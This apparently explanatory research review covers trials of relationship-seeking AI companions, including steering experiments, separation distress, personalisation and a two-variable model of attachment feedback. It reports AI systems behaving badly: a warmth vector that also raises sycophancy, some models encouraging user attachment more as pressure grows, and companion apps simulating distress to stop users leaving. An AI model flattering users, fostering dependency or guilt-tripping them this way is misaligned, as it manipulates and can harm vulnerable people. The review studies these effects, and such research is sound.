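Kirk and colleagues trained their vector on about 16,000 pairs of replies. One reply in each pair was relationship-seeking, with humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience or signs of investment in the user. The other was relationship-avoiding, meaning cold and formal. Training adjusted the vector until adding it made relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made relationship-avoiding replies more likely.

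The number λ sets how strongly the language model, Llama-3.1-70B, is steered. At 0 the model behaves as usual, and the main trial used −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. In a preliminary study, 297 people found the model steadily more relationship-seeking and almost no less coherent as λ rose. In simulated tests, requests such as "act more like a tool" barely changed the steered model's style, shifting it by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, compared with about 4 points for models that got their style from written instructions.

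The vector changed sycophancy as well as warmth. Sycophancy scores rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5, so some of the vector's effects on people may come from the AI agreeing with them.

### Liking less and wanting more

In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults, a sample matched to the census, talked to the AI for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person's λ, whether the conversations were about emotional topics or UK policy, and whether the AI remembered earlier sessions. About 90% of participants completed the trial. In a second trial, 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again a month later. People were not randomly assigned to one trial or the other, so comparisons of one session with a month of sessions are weaker evidence. Neither trial had a comparison group that didn't talk to an AI.

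Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure of an experience, from wanting, the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but an addict can crave a drug that no longer gives much pleasure. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking after each session how engaging and likeable the AI was. Their main measure of wanting was separation distress, meaning how strongly people agreed each week that they felt sad the conversations were over.

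The table compares the two relationship-seeking doses with the two relationship-avoiding ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Average difference | Over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI is | +7.4 | Gap shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it is | +0.2 (not significant) | No clear change |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 | Gap shrank |
| Separation distress | +6.0 | Gap grew |

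People gradually came to like the relationship-seeking AI less and the reserved one more, at about the same rate. A developer who trains on first impressions would therefore overestimate how much users will enjoy a relationship-seeking assistant a month later.

Separation distress rose by an average of 1.92 points a week, and by a further 0.61 points for each unit of λ. These estimates imply that the gap between warm and cold AIs grew from about 4.7 points in the first week to 7.4 in the last. But most of the rise in distress came in the final week, when people were about to lose the AI for good, so some of it may be ordinary sadness at an ending, which would have appeared whenever the study stopped.

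Engagement, attachment and interest in future companionship peaked at a relationship-seeking dose of λ = 0.5 and were lower at λ = 1. Because only five doses were tested, the true peak could lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 language models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that relationship-seeking was increasing. The median 2025 model matched λ = 0.28, not far below the dose with the strongest effects.

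Liking and distress both rose in 45.2% of participants. In another 23.0%, liking fell while distress rose, a pattern that Kirk and colleagues call a signal of dependency. HACD-H counts growing dependency as social intelligence, so it would score this pattern as a gain. The relationship-seeking AI produced one additional case of the pattern for every 23 people, or one for every 11 when the conversations were also emotional. Participants were grouped only by the direction of their trends, so a tiny fall in liking counts the same as a large one.

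The warm AI lifted people's mood during a session by 2.5 points more than the cold one, but this advantage faded. After four weeks, emotional health (a score based on depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) was practically the same with either AI. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so in a general population any average benefit or harm from warmth itself must be very small. Social health (loneliness and social connection) did not differ significantly either.

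People who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed policy. Kirk and colleagues suggest that this is a missed benefit rather than a direct harm. In a non-randomised comparison with people who had only one session, the policy group had improved and the emotional group had stayed about the same.

### Why self-reinforcing demand remains a hypothesis

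At the end of the four weeks, people with a relationship-seeking AI rated their likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future an average of 5.83 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 100, than people with a relationship-avoiding one (95% interval 3.20 to 8.46). Because the AI's level of relationship-seeking was assigned at random and the analysis adjusted for earlier intentions, this is good evidence that the AI's behaviour caused the difference. A single session had no significant effect a month later.

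Kirk and colleagues suggest that such AI may create self-reinforcing cycles of demand, in which using a companion increases people's desire for one. In support, they also report that separation distress predicted the intention to seek companionship (β = 0.504). If that coefficient is in scale points and distress causes the intention, the 6-point effect on distress would account for about 3 points of the 5.83-point effect on intention.

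However, distress was not randomised, so its correlation with the intention to find another companion may not be causal. A lonely person might feel sad when the conversations end and also plan to find another companion, even if the sadness had no influence on the plan. People who give high ratings on every question would also produce this correlation. Randomising λ doesn't solve the problem, because λ may affect distress and intention by separate routes.

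The trial also could not contain a complete feedback loop. Everyone had the same schedule, so a person who wanted more conversation could not have it, and λ stayed the same however attached they became. The trial therefore measured only the AI's influence on the person. To find out whether wanting leads to more use, researchers would have to let people choose how often to return, or record what they did after the study.

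The behavioural evidence is mixed. When participants could spend extra unpaid time saying goodbye to the AI, 44% did, and they reported much more separation distress than those who didn't. But the relationship-seeking doses did not produce significantly more goodbyes overall than the relationship-avoiding ones, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest AI.

Another randomised trial points to a similar change in preferences. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, describe a study with OpenAI in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day over 28 days. Among those assigned personal topics, the preference for discussing personal issues with an AI rose by 11.6% and the preference for a human fell by 10.3%. Preferences changed little among those assigned non-personal topics. Shi and colleagues call this path dependence, because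 a good experience with AI support makes people more likely to choose it again. As in the steering trial, though, the outcome was a stated preference, and the researchers set the schedule.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* found that, over three weeks, users became nearly as likely to seek personal advice from a sycophantic AI as from close friends and family, and they reported less satisfaction with their real-world interactions.

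### Does it matter whether the AI adapts?

Many models of mutual influence assume that an AI affects people differently when it adapts to them. The memory condition in the steering trial partly tested this assumption. People clearly noticed the memory, rating it 83.6 out of 100, compared with 33.0 for the AI without one. It had no detectable effect on liking or psychological health, but it made the AI seem slightly more like a friend. Warmth alone gave people some impression of being known, since they rated the relationship-seeking AI as 13.2 points more personalised even when it had no memory.

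Akbulut and colleagues mainly studied personalisation in their September 2026 trial. The 992 people in their analysis spent 15 to 20 minutes a day for five days asking an AI for advice about their relationships. The AI received summaries of earlier sessions for one group, a profile drawn from a survey for a second, and no information about the participant for a baseline group.

Closeness to the AI rose by 0.15 points per session from a base of around 4, and personalisation had no significant effect on the level or the growth. People also came to see the AI as more competent and useful over the days, at similar rates in all groups. Repeated exposure therefore seems to explain more of these changes than personalisation does.

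The trial leaves it uncertain whether memory made closeness grow faster. The estimated extra growth with memory was 0.03 points per session with a standard error of 0.03, so the data are compatible with anything from a slight reduction to an extra 0.09, which would be more than half of the growth in the baseline group. The trial also can't show that contact with an AI caused the growth shared by the groups, because there was no group without an AI. Closeness may have grown because people became more comfortable with the study itself or because the topics changed from day to day.

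Personalisation also covered only part of what an adaptive companion can do. In a pilot, the AI sometimes escalated the emotional content of the conversation, so Akbulut and colleagues told the AI in all three groups not to do this. That was sensible for the participants, but it removed a likely route for a feedback loop. The trial tested whether people grow closer to an AI that knows facts about them, but it did not test the effect of an AI answering their affection with more affection.

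One exploratory result does resemble a feedback loop. The number of personal details that people disclosed rose by 0.16 per session in the baseline group and by 0.25 in the memory group. The more they disclosed, the more the AI could remember, which may have encouraged further disclosure. However, Akbulut and colleagues did not correct this result for multiple comparisons, and people in the memory group did not report more intimate conversations.

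The kind of personalisation also affected how comfortable people felt asking other humans for advice. After the study, the baseline and memory groups felt less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts, while the survey group's comfort with asking friends and experts did not fall. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that an AI that draws on a large file of answers feels more like a machine and is less likely to replace a human adviser, but they did not test this explanation.

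### From an old companion to a new chatbot

People who already have an AI companion may react differently from the general public. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 users of the companion services Replika and Character.AI, then asked some of them to talk to a plain chatbot based on GPT-4.1 once a week for four weeks. The chatbot received earlier conversations as context, so it could adapt to each person. The first session had 110 participants and the last had 84.

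Participants rated the new chatbot on the same seven-point scales as their own companion. The figures show how far it fell short:

| Measure | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Intensity of the relationship | 0.92 | 1.17 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Expected distress if the AI were taken away | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Attachment to the new companion began close to the level for the person's old companion, fell in the second week and then recovered. Hwang and colleagues interpret the recovery as a new relationship developing, and predict that most ratings would match those for the old companion after two to four more sessions. But attachment was hardly higher in week 4 than in week 1, and expected distress, the measure closest to emotional dependence, did not move toward the level for the old companion.

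The prediction comes from fitting a parabola, which must keep rising once it has turned upwards. By time point 8, the fitted curve puts attachment to the plain chatbot almost three points above attachment to the person's own companion, which is hard to believe. People who disliked the chatbot may also have been more likely to leave, which would make the remaining group look more attached. No comparison group showed how ratings change when people merely answer the same questions every week.

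The more convincing result is that how people felt about their own companion strongly predicted how they felt about the new chatbot. This makes the correlation between distress and future intentions in the steering trial harder to interpret, since people seem to differ in how readily they become attached to any AI. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) similarly reports that, in the trial Shi and colleagues describe, people who trusted the chatbot more at the start, or found it more socially attractive, became more dependent on it.

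### How an AI responds to attachment

*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) tested the other half of the loop, the effect of the person's attachment on the AI, in eight language models that were free to use in April 2026. Claude Sonnet 4 simulated users who grew steadily more attached over up to 12 turns. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 then separately rated how much each reply encouraged the attachment, on a scale from 0 to 3.

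Under the strongest pressure from the user, encouragement of attachment rose by about 0.3 points per turn in Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, a rate that would cover the whole scale in ten turns. It did not change in GPT-5 and fell very slightly in two Claude models. The response to attachment therefore varies between models, and developers can apparently change it.

The size of the response is uncertain. The two judges ranked the models almost identically, but the first judge's scores showed a significant overall increase in six of the eight models under combined pressure, and the second's in only four. The simulated users were also instructed to keep escalating even when the AI resisted, so the test measures only how the AI responds to the user.

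Commercial companions can become more relationship-seeking when the user pulls away, rather than when the user becomes more attached. De Freitas (2026) argues in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* that some apps simulate distress in the AI to discourage people from leaving, which exploits the human urge to care for others. One user interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) had a companion that constantly asked her to reassure it of her love.

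### A two-variable illustration

The model below is an illustration and not a published theory. Let A be a person's attachment, measured as separation distress from 0 to 100, and R the AI's relationship-seeking on the scale of λ. Each week,

A(next) = A + e + a·R − d·A

R(next) = R + k·(R₀ + b·A − R).

Here e is the growth in attachment from contact alone, a is the effect of relationship-seeking, and d is the share of attachment that fades each week. R₀ is the AI's default warmth, b is how strongly it responds to attachment, and k is how quickly it does so. If the variables settle, attachment ends at

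A = (e + a·R₀)/(d − ab),

and the loop gain is ab/d.

| Coefficient | Evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| a | Kirk and colleagues randomised fixed levels of R | The effect of warmth without sycophancy |
| e | Attachment or closeness grew on average at all doses in Kirk and colleagues and in all groups in Akbulut and colleagues | A group without AI |
| d | None of these trials | Measurements after the AI is gone |
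| b and k | Singh, Keavney and colleagues measured changes within a conversation | Real users and longer periods |
| a and b together | Akbulut and colleagues compared AIs with and without memory | An AI whose warmth also adapts |

The study by Hwang and colleagues shows how A changed but not why, because the analysis did not track the chatbot's warmth. The researchers collected chat logs, so they could still score R for each week and try to fit both equations.

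The steering trial allows a rough estimate of the gain. In week 4, the 7.4-point gap in distress corresponded to a difference of 1.5 in average λ, or about 5 points per unit. If the gap had nearly settled by then, a/d is about 5. If a very responsive AI moved from λ = −1 to λ = 1 as attachment rose from 0 to 100, b would be 0.02 and the gain would be 0.1. For the gain to reach 1, a user would have to react ten times as strongly as the average participant. A runaway loop through warmth therefore looks unlikely for most people over a month, but the averages are a poor guide to how an unusually vulnerable user would react, and the gap might have kept growing after week 4.

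The dose-response curve would limit the loop further. It peaks at λ = 0.5, which the straight-line term a·R can't represent. With a curved term, extra warmth would increase attachment below the peak and reduce it above, so an AI that became too affectionate would put people off. An AI that pleads with departing users has a negative b. It would counteract each attempt to withdraw, which could keep a person dependent even without runaway attachment.

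The equations leave out a second possible loop, in which attachment leads to more use, less human company and then more attachment. Year-long observational studies partly support it. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed Character.AI users for about a year and found that sustained companionship predicted less interaction with people and, through that, lower wellbeing. Only 439 of the 1,182 participants completed the second survey, although the analysis included an attempt to correct for this. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults for 12 months. More chatbot use predicted greater loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected. Each direction of influence has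 some support, but from different measures.

A plausible curve would not validate the two-variable model. Researchers have long simulated attachment between infants and parents and between romantic partners. *Beyond Anxiety and Avoidance* (2026) sets a better standard for such models, which is that their variables should be measurable repeatedly in real people and should add information beyond fixed attachment scores and simpler time-series models.

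Steering could also simplify the proposed trial in which some people get an assistant that has adapted to someone else. In one group, λ would rise or fall each week with the person's own attachment score, within safe limits. Each person in a second group would get the sequence of λ values used for someone in the first. The swap would involve only the AI's warmth, so no private information would move between users. If the gain is 0.1, differences in attachment between people should end up about 11% larger in the first group, so the trial would need a very large sample to detect the loop.
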